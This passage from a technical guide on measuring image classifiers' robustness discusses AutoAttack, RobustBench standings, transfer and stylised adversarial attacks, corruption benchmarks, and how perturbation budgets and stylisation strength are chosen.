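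The choice of attack can change a model's robustness score, as a small demonstration in the RobustBench documentation shows. Croce and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model that labelled 46 of 50 clean images correctly and attacked it with ε = 8/255. After a plain PGD attack, the model labelled 29 images correctly, or 58%. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced this to 27, and a further run with a different loss left 26, or 52%. A difference of three images is too small to estimate the general size of the effect, but the documentation also includes a full-scale case. Rice, Wong and Kolter had reported a robust accuracy of 58% for one of their CIFAR-10 models, and a stronger evaluation reduced it to 53.42%.

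Some defences lose almost all their robust accuracy when the attack improves. In late 2020 the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* included four published defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, although all four had clean accuracies of around 90% on ordinary photographs.

### AutoAttack

The stronger evaluation in these cases was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order. Each attack runs only on the images that the model has labelled correctly under every earlier attack, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four.

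AutoAttack first runs a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and shortens its steps when progress stalls. It then runs the same algorithm with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, which is computed from the model's raw class scores (logits). This loss divides the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong-class score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

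The division keeps the second attack working when the model's scores are scaled up. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, so the ratio is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's answer to any image, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer may round the cross-entropy and its gradient to zero. An attack that follows this gradient then can't tell how to change the image. The ratio is still 0.4, so the second attack works as well as before.

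Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict a chosen wrong class, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes without using gradients and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, so it can succeed where gradients are missing or misleading.

AutoAttack became the standard partly because it needs no tuning. Before it, each research group chose its own step size and number of steps, and a group testing its own defence had little incentive to find the settings that reduced its accuracy most. Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack because it combines attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't, has no settings to adjust, and found lower robust accuracies than the original papers had reported for almost all the models they examined.

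A defence can resist the four attacks in a fixed suite, whether or not its developers intended this, and still be vulnerable to others. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence after studying how it works. For example, a CIFAR-100 model called MeanSparse adds an operation to an existing robust network. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.) In a copy of RobustBench's leaderboard from 3 April 2026, MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.67% for the network it was built on. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced MeanSparse's accuracy to 42.25%, eliminating the apparent improvement.

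### Checks on an attack

A standard check for whether an attack is too weak is to increase its number of steps. If the attack keeps the best perturbation it has found, more steps should never raise the model's accuracy, so a rise suggests a bad step size or a programming error. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needed more steps.

Evaluators can also test the attack by removing the limit on its budget, which should drive accuracy to zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model gives that grey image a single label, which can be right for at most a tenth of a test set with ten equally common classes. A budget of 1 allows any image. The damage to the pictures doesn't matter for this test. If a model still scores 30% with an unlimited budget, the attack has failed to find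 errors that certainly exist.

Attacks that use a model's gradients have more information than attacks that don't, so they should succeed at least as often. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, causes errors on many images where the gradient-based attack PGD failed, the model's gradients are probably misleading. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. It can happen when a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere because very small changes to the input don't affect the output, even though a slightly larger change would cause an error.

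These checks can expose a weak attack, but an attack that passes all three may still miss perturbations that a person studying the defence would find.

### Test sets made on another model

A direct attack is fair in the sense that each model is tested on the worst perturbations the attack could find for it. But anyone checking the images has to inspect a new set whenever the model changes.

An evaluator can make adversarial images on one model, called the source or surrogate, and use the same images to test others. This is the simplest option when the developer keeps the tested model's weights secret. It works to some extent because adversarial perturbations transfer, meaning that a change computed on one network often misleads another.

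How often adversarial images transfer to other networks depends heavily on the attack. Wang and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 to make several test sets, all with ε = 16/255, and then tested other networks on them. The table shows the percentage of images that each network mislabelled. GRA is an attack designed to transfer well.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin transformer | ViT |
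|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 70.9 | 46.3 |

The ten-step attack fools ResNet-50 almost every time but harms the other three networks less than the one-step attack does. The extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not have. Momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones, partly corrects this.

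An evaluator would measure the ViT's accuracy as 92.5% on the ten-step images and 53.7% on the GRA images, which were made on the same source with the same budget. Neither figure is close to the ViT's robust accuracy, which would probably be near zero under a direct attack of this strength. Wang and colleagues also found that some published transfer attacks did not outperform established ones under identical conditions, and concluded that some earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

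The source model can matter as much as the attack. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the model while it is learning and train it to give the original labels to the attacked images. Jiang and Chen used each network to make a test set from 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested four standard models on both sets. The four models' average accuracy was 56.0% on the set from the standard source and 24.0% on the set from the adversarially trained source.

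Many transfer attacks randomly resize and pad the image by default before computing each gradient, because this usually makes the perturbation less dependent on the source model. Jiang and Chen's main finding is that this default can weaken the attack when the source is adversarially trained. It raised the error rate from 44.0% to 58.6% for the standard source but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who left the setting on with the adversarially trained source would therefore overestimate the tested models' accuracy by about 10 points. As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing distorts the gradient in both cases but removes noise only where there is much to remove, and that adversarially trained networks have less noisy gradients. The effect was close to zero on CIFAR-100.

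The choice of source model can even change which kind of model looks more robust. Awad and colleagues used eight source models, half of them adversarially trained, to make test sets from 2,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/255. They then tested 16 larger models, again half of them adversarially trained. The table gives the average accuracy of the tested models.

| Test set made on | Standard models tested | Adversarially trained models tested |
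|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training appears to help in the first row but to make a model worse in the second. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models learn similar features and therefore share weaknesses. These models also often make more errors on clean images, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the low 13.16%, since the averages do not separate those errors from flips. The attack budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet. But neither point explains why the same models scored 35 points higher on images from standard sources, so a test set transferred from standard sources can greatly overstate their robustness.

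Attack success rates can also be confusing because they depend on which images are counted. Jiang and Chen point out that the rate can cover all images, only those the tested model classifies correctly when clean, or only those that both models classify correctly. In their experiment, the harm from resizing on the adversarially trained source was 10.3 points by the first count and 12.1 by the second, and only the second measures how often the tested model's correct predictions become wrong.

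A transferred set can still serve as a fixed synthetic shift, like noise or stylisation, and people can check its images once. But a model's accuracy on that set is not its robust accuracy.

### RobustBench and its standings

RobustBench runs direct attacks under common rules so that scores from different papers are comparable. It sets ε to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the figures in the submitted paper. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy in a separate column as the best known value.

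Croce and colleagues accept classifiers onto their leaderboard only if they meet three conditions. The model's gradients must generally not be zero. The model must always give the same output for the same image, because randomness makes gradients noisy and can change the answer from one run to the next. It must also not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The rules may also exclude some good defences, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge can bias the leaderboard. They say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

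The table shows the leading ℓ∞ entries in a 22 May 2026 copy of Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models, plus a normally trained network for comparison. The full leaderboard has slightly more models.

| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
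| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with the MIMIR method | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

These standings probably predate the copy. According to an August 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, RobustBench's code repository was last changed on 31 March that year. Both leading entries come from papers first published in 2023 or 2024, and there may be better models that nobody has submitted.

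Robust accuracy has still risen a lot since the early entries. The best CIFAR-10 model in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, about 8 points below the current leader. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 29.22%, less than half the current best. MixedNUTS, which combines a standard network with a robust one, has a higher clean accuracy on ImageNet (81.48%) than the most robust model, and its robust accuracy is only about a point lower.

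AutoAttack only attacks images that the model labels correctly when clean, so the difference between clean and adversarial accuracy is the share of test images whose predicted label the attack changes from correct to incorrect. This share is 19.97% for the leading CIFAR-10 model and 18.94% for the leading ImageNet model. Some of these images may be damaged, and the paper that introduced the CIFAR-10 model examined this possibility with human participants.

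A high place on the leaderboard also shows robustness only to the kind of change the budget allows. Croce and colleagues tested one standard model and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model, whose robust accuracy is 0%, labelled 74.4% of the foggy images correctly, while the other three labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that collection, but fog changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Repainting a photograph in another style does too, and an attacker can optimise the repainting to mislead a model if the norm bound is dropped.

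## What happens when a style change is itself optimised to mislead?

Stylized-ImageNet applies the style of a randomly chosen painting to each photograph, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the most harmful small change. Evaluators combine these approaches in two ways. Some search for the colours, style or feature statistics that raise the model's loss most. Others run an ordinary norm-bounded attack on images that have already been altered, such as photographs with added fog. Searching over appearance can find weaknesses that random styles miss, but it can also erase the object. Attacking altered images is less likely to erase it, but the score can be harder to interpret.

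### Searching over chains of ordinary edits

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, search over edits that most photo software offers, such as changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness or the strength of red. Each edit comes in up to 30 strengths, which makes 211 options. A chain applies several options in a row, with repeats allowed, so there are about 9.4 million chains of three edits and over 400 billion chains of five.

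The search aims to find the chain that lowers the model's accuracy the most. It applies the same chain to every image, which produces a single shifted test set that a person can judge from a sample. The search needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

Volpi and Murino tried two search methods. Random search draws chains of edits at random and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. Evolutionary search starts with ten random chains, favours those that lower accuracy more, swaps parts between them and occasionally replaces an edit. The table gives the lowest accuracy each method found, averaged over several models, image samples or runs.

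| Task | Edits in chain | Clean accuracy | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Labelling each pixel of street scenes (CamVid) | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% | 31.1% |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% |

Most random chains of edits did little harm to the digit classifier. An evaluator who tried a few dozen and averaged the results would probably have called it robust. Evolutionary search needed only about 310 trials to find a chain more harmful than 99.9% of random ones. Its advantage over random search is less clear on CIFAR-10, where it had about three times as many trials and its results varied widely.

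No norm bound limits these changes, and the search does not require them to preserve the image's content. Volpi and Murino acknowledge this as a fair criticism. They rely instead on mild edits and short chains, and leave an explicit constraint to future work.

The training experiments also serve as a retraining control, though Volpi and Murino did not present them as one. They retrained the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, repeatedly adding the most harmful chains found so far to training. Evolutionary search against the retrained networks then lowered accuracy only to 97.7% on digits and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, so most of the original fall on these two tasks was genuine misclassification.

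The face detector test has no such control. The images were only 64 pixels wide, and Volpi and Murino noticed that the detector tended to fail when an edit had hidden or degraded features such as the nose. A person might also struggle to find a face in some of these images, so the 17.4% cannot be read as the detector's error alone.

### Adversarial feature statistics

AdaIN gives a photograph the channel means and standard deviations of a painting. Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, let an attack choose these statistics instead. Their method, adversarial batch normalisation or AdvBN, changes the features f of each channel to

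f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ(f)) + δ_μ · μ(f)

where μ(f) is the channel's mean over a batch of images. Setting both multipliers to 1 leaves the features unchanged. Projected gradient descent adjusts the multipliers to raise the classifier's loss, keeping each within ε of 1.

This bound resembles a perturbation budget but limits a relative change in features, and Wu and colleagues' preferred setting is loose. With ε = 1.1, a multiplier can be anything from −0.1 to 2.1. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2. If δ_σ = 2 and δ_μ = 1, the values become 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the pattern stands out more. If δ_σ = 0 and δ_μ is still 1, all four values become 2, and the channel no longer records where its pattern occurs. The bound therefore allows the attack to erase a channel's layout, which style transfer is supposed to preserve.

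Wu and colleagues proposed AdvBN for training. They feed the altered features straight into the later layers of a network, so that it learns to tolerate them. Using these features as a test is awkward because there may be no image that would produce them, and an error on them would then not be an error on any image.

Wu and colleagues turned the altered features into images with a decoder like AdaIN's, and used the rest of VGG-19 to compute the loss. They converted the whole ImageNet validation set this way and called the result ImageNet-AdvBN. In their example, a ResNet-50 is 99.9% confident that the original photograph shows a goldfinch, but its top answer for the AdvBN copy is hen-of-the-woods, a fungus, with 10.3% confidence. Because the attack used VGG-19, ImageNet-AdvBN tests ResNet-50 on transferred attacks rather than direct ones.

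Wu and colleagues report that accuracy is consistently lower on ImageNet-AdvBN. They also show a dog whose fur has become smooth and a zebra that has lost its stripes. People may still recognise the zebra from its outline, or they may call it a horse, but the model's loss is the same either way. The decoder can also change a picture by itself, so the right baseline is a copy decoded with both multipliers at 1, which Wu and colleagues include in their illustrations.

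Training with AdvBN raised a ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 7.4% to 11.9%, so training on worst-case feature statistics gives only modest protection against styles taken from real paintings. Stronger attacks during training helped up to a point and then hurt. Wu and colleagues suggest that very large changes to the statistics make the features too noisy to be useful, which is also a reason to distrust tests that use such large changes.

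### A recent stylised attack

In *STAR* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues optimise the pixels of the picture directly. Their method extends the slow style transfer of Gatys and colleagues, and it minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = 100 · L_content + 1000 · L_style + 5 · L_edge + 5 · L_smooth + 1000 · L_adv

The content loss compares the picture with the photograph, and the style loss compares it with the artwork. L_edge penalises changes to outlines, L_smooth penalises speckle, and L_adv pushes a source network towards a wrong answer. The attack also favours pictures that still mislead the source network after small further changes, because these are more likely to mislead other networks.

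Luo and colleagues used ten artworks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For attacks built using ResNet-50, they report a success rate of about 99% on that network and between 84% and 100% on five others. They measured image quality with three automatic scores. SSIM compares local brightness and structure, LPIPS compares network features, and NIMA predicts how attractive people would find the image. They report no test in which people named the object, and the original label may no longer fit an image even if it is attractive and has crisp outlines.

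It is also unclear what limits the change. Luo and colleagues call the attack unrestricted and describe applying an overall ℓ∞ limit only for "norm-bounded results", but their settings include such a limit, of 16/255. With that limit, no pixel value could move by more than about 6% of its range, far too little to repaint a photograph fully. Without it, the content and edge losses discourage large changes but do not prevent them, because a large enough fall in L_adv can outweigh a high content loss.

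The most useful result for an evaluator is that without the adversarial term, L_adv, the success rate was still 71% according to the paper's text, or 85% according to its table. If Luo and colleagues removed the whole term, as the table's label implies, ordinary stylisation with no adversarial aim was enough to change most answers, which would fit the very low scores on Stylized-ImageNet. An evaluator should therefore run the same stylisation without the adversarial term and attribute only the difference in success rate to the adversarial search. Here that difference is 28 or 14 percentage points, since the success rate with the term was 99%.

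### What takes the place of the norm bound

Limiting each pixel's change to 4/255 makes it unlikely that an attack will remove the object, though it does not prove that the object survives. None of these searches over appearance has a comparable safeguard. The adversarial loss is highest when the model is confidently wrong, and removing the object is an effective way to cause such an error. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) states that an unrestricted example must stay faithful to the original image's meaning, or the attack loses its purpose.

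*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines this requirement with three conditions. The first two together mean that the model misclassifies the image, judged against the label people most often give. The third is that people rate altered images about as free of modification as real ones.

Their experiment measured the last condition by having 346 participants each rate 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed if the average rating of its images was demonstrably within 0.2 of the average for the real ones. None of the six attacks passed, whether they changed colours or used diffusion models, which generate realistic images. The test was demanding because the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which small changes would seldom have misled. Still, the result is a reason to ask for human data when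 papers such as *IDATA* (2026) describe unrestricted attacks as semantically plausible and harder to notice than bounded ones.

Whether an image looks unmodified is a separate question from whether its original label is still correct. A purple lizard is obviously edited, but it is still a lizard. A diffusion model could replace the lizard with a convincing newt, and people would rate the image as real even though the original label was now wrong. The evaluator therefore has to check the label separately, or have the search reject images that a reference model cannot recognise.

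### Attacking images that have already shifted

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, instead ran norm-bounded attacks on shifted images. For each source dataset they used 79 test sets, made up of four natural shifts and 15 corruptions at five severities each. The natural sets for ImageNet include ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. They evaluated 706 models, most of them adversarially trained, and weighted the natural shifts and the corruptions equally when averaging the results.

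Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The drop varied widely by type of shift. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, fog lowered robust accuracy by 30 points and reduced contrast lowered it by 32. Gaussian noise lowered it by only 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one model.

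A model's robust accuracy on the original test set was usually a good guide to its robust accuracy under shift. For most shifts, a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the lines were

robust accuracy under natural shift ≈ 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.3

robust accuracy under corruption ≈ 0.79 × original robust accuracy − 4.2

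A model with an original robust accuracy of 60% should therefore reach about 32% under natural shift and 43% under corruption. Even a model with an original robust accuracy of 100% should average only 66% across the two. On ImageNet the corresponding ceiling is 43%. These ceilings come from extending the lines far beyond any existing model, so they describe the trend for current training methods and do not set a limit on new ones.

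Original scores predicted performance less well for noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. The fit for these shifts got even worse when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models. A high original score is therefore less useful for choosing between two leading models, when an evaluator is most likely to need it, than for separating good models from bad ones.

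Li and colleagues also tried unfamiliar attacks on the original images, including an optimised colour change called ReColor. Ordinary ℓ∞ robust accuracy predicted robustness to ReColor well, with an R² of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on ImageNet. For StAdv, which shifts pixels, R² was only 0.10 and 0.52 respectively. For these models, a norm-bounded test is a reasonable substitute for testing against one kind of optimised appearance change, but a poor substitute for testing against optimised distortions of shape.

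### When the two effects add and when one hides the other

Li and colleagues' results for individual CIFAR-10 models can be used to check whether the accuracy lost when shifted images are attacked is the sum of the losses from the shift alone and the attack alone. If it is, accuracy under both should equal accuracy under shift plus robust accuracy minus clean accuracy, which is given in the last column of the table.

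| Model | Clean | Shift only | Attack only | Both | Both, if losses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, 2020 | 83.3% | 65.0% | 43.3% | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| Carmon, 2019 | 89.7% | 71.6% | 59.8% | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| Wang, 2023 (WideResNet-70-16) | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 44.5% | 53.6% |
| Diffenderfer, 2021 (trained for corruptions) | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | below zero |

For Wong's model, the shift and the attack together reduce accuracy by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. For Wang's, the combined loss is 9 points larger than the sum. The attack lowers that model's accuracy by about 22 points on the original images but about 32 on the shifted ones. A likely reason is that the shift moves many images closer to the decision boundary. The model still labels them correctly, but a small attack is then enough to change the label.

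A second effect works in the opposite direction, because some images that fail under the shift would also have failed under the attack, and each image counts as an error only once. This overlap is larger for models with lower robust accuracy. The near-perfect addition for Wong's model is therefore probably a coincidence, with the two effects cancelling out.

The attack hides the effect of the shift on Diffenderfer's model. The model scores 0.5% on the combined test, only half a point below its score under attack alone. An evaluator who saw just those two scores could not tell that the shift lowers the model's accuracy by 13 points on unattacked images, or that its accuracy under shift is the highest of the four models in the table. The same will happen with any normally trained network whose robust accuracy is already near zero.

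*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. This is compatible with the linear relationships that Li and colleagues found between robust accuracy on one set of images and robust accuracy on another. An evaluator who runs the combined test should report all four accuracies and reduce ε if accuracy under attack alone is close to zero.

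The usual budget may also be less safe on shifted images than on clean ones. Suppose an object is 80 of the 255 brightness steps brighter than its background, and a corruption reduces the contrast to a fifth, leaving a difference of 16 steps. An attack with ε = 8/255 can then remove the difference by darkening the object by eight steps and brightening the background by eight. This could partly explain why fog and low contrast were so harmful in Li and colleagues' tests. An evaluator would need to look at the images after the attack, as well as after the corruption, before blaming the model for those losses.

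## How is the strength of a single shift set?

Every shifted test set has a strength setting, such as ε for an attack, α for stylisation or a severity level for fog. Evaluators learn little about the model if the setting is too low, but if it is too high, objects start to disappear and wrong answers are no longer evidence against the model. Evaluators mostly use conventional values, and the reasons for those conventions differ.

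### Norms and customary budgets

For a perturbation δ that changes colour value i by δ_i, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|

‖δ‖2 = √(Σ δ_i²)

The ℓ2 norm grows with every value that changes, while the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues allow changes of up to 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, cannot be compared directly because they measure different things. If an attack changes all d values of an image by the full ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attack that spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the same image can change each value by only about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. If it uses the whole budget on one value,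 it can change that value by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, robust accuracy under one is not simply a stricter version of robust accuracy under the other.

Budgets also aren't directly comparable across image sizes. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the customary ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.09. That is 3.5 times the CIFAR-10 figure, although ε is half as large. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the larger picture, would move each value by a third of a step, so rounding to whole steps would remove the change.

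An ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit per pixel at any image size, but a larger image gives the attack more values to change. This matters on ImageNet, where models process images at different resolutions. At 384 × 384 pixels, a budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 10.4. Croce and colleagues still use 4/255 for every model because the ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately. They acknowledge that attacks on models with different resolutions are not fully comparable, and treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture.

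Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier researchers, who chose them to leave the true label unchanged. Whether the thresholds do this depends partly on the list of classes. A change that leaves a photograph recognisable as a bird might still hide the markings that distinguish two species of sparrow. The size of a change is also an incomplete guide to whether the label still applies, as the two altered photographs of a tennis ball showed.

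### What people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how visible these budgets are. They asked 330 people, recruited online, to judge whether photographs of birds contained a perturbation. Each participant saw each of ten photographs five times, once clean and once at each of four ℓ∞ budgets (1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). The images were 224 pixels wide, and the perturbations came from attacks on one of two networks.

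Participants did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, and almost always missed the smallest perturbation. They noticed perturbations of 4/255 and above more than half the time, and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. Guessing can't explain the high rate at 8/255, because people who answered "perturbed" indiscriminately would also have reported the smallest perturbations.

The conditions favoured detection, because the instructions showed examples of a strong and a weak perturbation and participants saw several versions of each photograph. Someone who glanced at a single image without being warned would probably notice less. The results are for pictures much larger than those in CIFAR-10, where the customary budget is 8/255. For ImageNet-sized pictures, they suggest that an alert viewer will often notice a perturbation at the customary 4/255.

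Redgrave and Czajka conclude that a perturbation of 8/255 may be too easy to spot to count as a successful attack, and that small budgets pose the greater risk where a human operator watches the system. Whether people can spot a perturbation is a different standard from the one behind RobustBench, since a viewer can notice speckle on a bird and still name the bird. A test in which people name the object is needed to find out whether 8/255 can make it unrecognisable.

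The survey is most useful for weak attacks. On the same collection of birds, a normally trained ResNet-50 labelled 73.72% of clean images correctly but only 0.15% under attack at 1/255. People almost always miss a change of that size, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to damaged images. A weak attack therefore gives more reliable evidence of genuine misclassification than a strong one.

### The stylisation coefficient

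For stylised images, the usual setting is AdaIN's coefficient α. If f is the encoder, which computes features, and g is the decoder, a photograph c in the style of a painting s becomes

T(c, s, α) = g((1 − α) · f(c) + α · AdaIN(f(c), f(s)))

The decoder receives the photograph's own features at α = 0 and the fully restyled ones at α = 1. In the earlier example, AdaIN changed a channel's values from 1, 1, 3 and 3 to 6, 6, 14 and 14. At α = 0.5 the decoder would receive 3.5, 3.5, 8.5 and 8.5. The channel's mean and standard deviation both change in proportion to α, but the picture may not, because the decoder is not linear.

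The coefficient α sets the fraction of the distance that the features move from the photograph's original features, f(c), towards the fully stylised ones, AdaIN(f(c), f(s)). The shift is therefore α · (AdaIN(f(c), f(s)) − f(c)). The distance is small when the painting's statistics already resemble the photograph's and large when they don't, so two images stylised at α = 0.5 can differ greatly in how much they have changed. Huang and Belongie offered the coefficient as a control for users who wanted more or less style in a picture, a purpose that doesn't require equal values of α to produce equal changes.

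Other style-transfer programs use other scales. *Real-Time Style Transfer With Strength Control* (Kitov, 2019) describes several besides the loss weights used by Gatys and colleagues. An early fast method required a separately trained network for each strength, and at low strengths it often left blotches of style in otherwise unchanged pictures. Kitov trained his own network with strengths from 0 to 10, whereas AdaIN's scale stops at 1. To compare the two, he matched their levels by eye. A reported "strength 1" therefore gives little information about the images unless the paper also names the program.

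### A full sweep of α

Stylized-ImageNet uses only α = 1. In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their task was instance segmentation, in which a model finds each object in a picture, labels it and marks its pixels. They tested 68 trained models on the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, after applying the styles of randomly chosen paintings to the photographs.

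Theodoridis and colleagues made three versions of the test set, stylising the whole picture in one, only the objects in another and only the background in the third. The last two use COCO's hand-drawn object masks to confine the style. The team introduced them after noticing that strong stylisation could dissolve an object's outline, sometimes until the object merged with its surroundings.

They scored each model by its average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds, labels and outlines objects, and divided this by the model's score on the original photographs. The table gives the average of these relative scores, in per cent, across the types of model they compared.

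| Part stylised | Objects scored | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All | 58 | 18 |
| Whole picture | Small | 19 | 4 |
| Whole picture | Large | 78 | 28 |
| Objects only | All | 72 | 47 |
| Objects only | Large | 87 | 56 |
| Background only | Small | 63 | 63 |
| Background only | Large | 96 | 101 |

Surprisingly, the score was only 58% at α = 0, where the images contain no style from the painting. The models lost the other 42% of their performance because the encoder and decoder had slightly altered the images' textures and shapes. The score barely changed between α = 0 and α = 0.3, then fell to 18% at α = 1. About half of the loss at full strength therefore occurred before any style was added. A study that used only α = 1 could easily have attributed the whole loss to unfamiliar texture.

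Theodoridis and colleagues included a second series of images as a control for these artefacts. It mixes pixel values instead of features:

P(c, t_α, α) = (1 − α) · c + α · t_α

where t_α is the image that AdaIN produces at strength α. At α = 0 this gives back the untouched photograph, so the relative score is 100% by definition. At α = 1 it gives the same fully stylised picture as the main series. In between, it preserves the original edges for longer, which Theodoridis and colleagues confirmed by comparing maps of where brightness changes sharply. If a model does badly in the main series at a low α but well in the control, the likely cause is the artefacts. The main series has eleven strengths and the control adds nine new ones, which makes 20 copies of each version of the test set and, with the original photographs, 61 sets in all.

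The control is least confounded at α = 0. At α = 0.5, it mixes the photograph equally with a half-stylised picture, so it contains both less style and fewer artefacts than the main series at the same α. Either difference could cause a gap between the two curves in the middle of the range.

Pixel blending also can't show whether a fully stylised object is hard to find because its texture is strange or because its outline has gone, since both series end with the same picture. The masked versions help separate these two causes. For large objects, the score at α = 1 was 28% when the style covered the whole picture and 56% when it stopped at the object's edge. Stylising only the background didn't lower the score for large objects, so the difference probably comes more from the restored outline than from the untouched surroundings. To check whether confining any disturbance to the objects would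 have had the same effect, Theodoridis and colleagues repeated the test with salt-and-pepper noise, and they rejected that explanation.

The loss depends heavily on object size. Small objects lost four-fifths of their score at α = 0, so restyling the picture could lower it little further. Large objects lost only about a fifth at α = 0 and another half of the original score between α = 0 and α = 1, so unfamiliar texture and lost outlines mattered more for them. ImageNet photographs usually show one fairly large object, and naming it doesn't require tracing its edge, so the artefacts probably lower a classifier's score less than they lowered these models' scores. An evaluator can measure this loss by running the classifier at α = 0 and using that score as a baseline alongside the clean one.

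The model types ranked in much the same order across the whole range of α, so one value would have been enough to rank them. Theodoridis and colleagues needed the full range to find out why the scores fell.

### Five levels of corruption

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation set at five discrete levels of severity, which makes 75 shifted copies. Each level is a preselected setting of the program that produces the corruption, such as the amount of noise. They used several levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, and they wanted a wide range, "from negligible to pulverizing". This explains why there are weak and strong levels, but not where level 3 should lie or whether level 3 fog should be as severe as level 3 blur.

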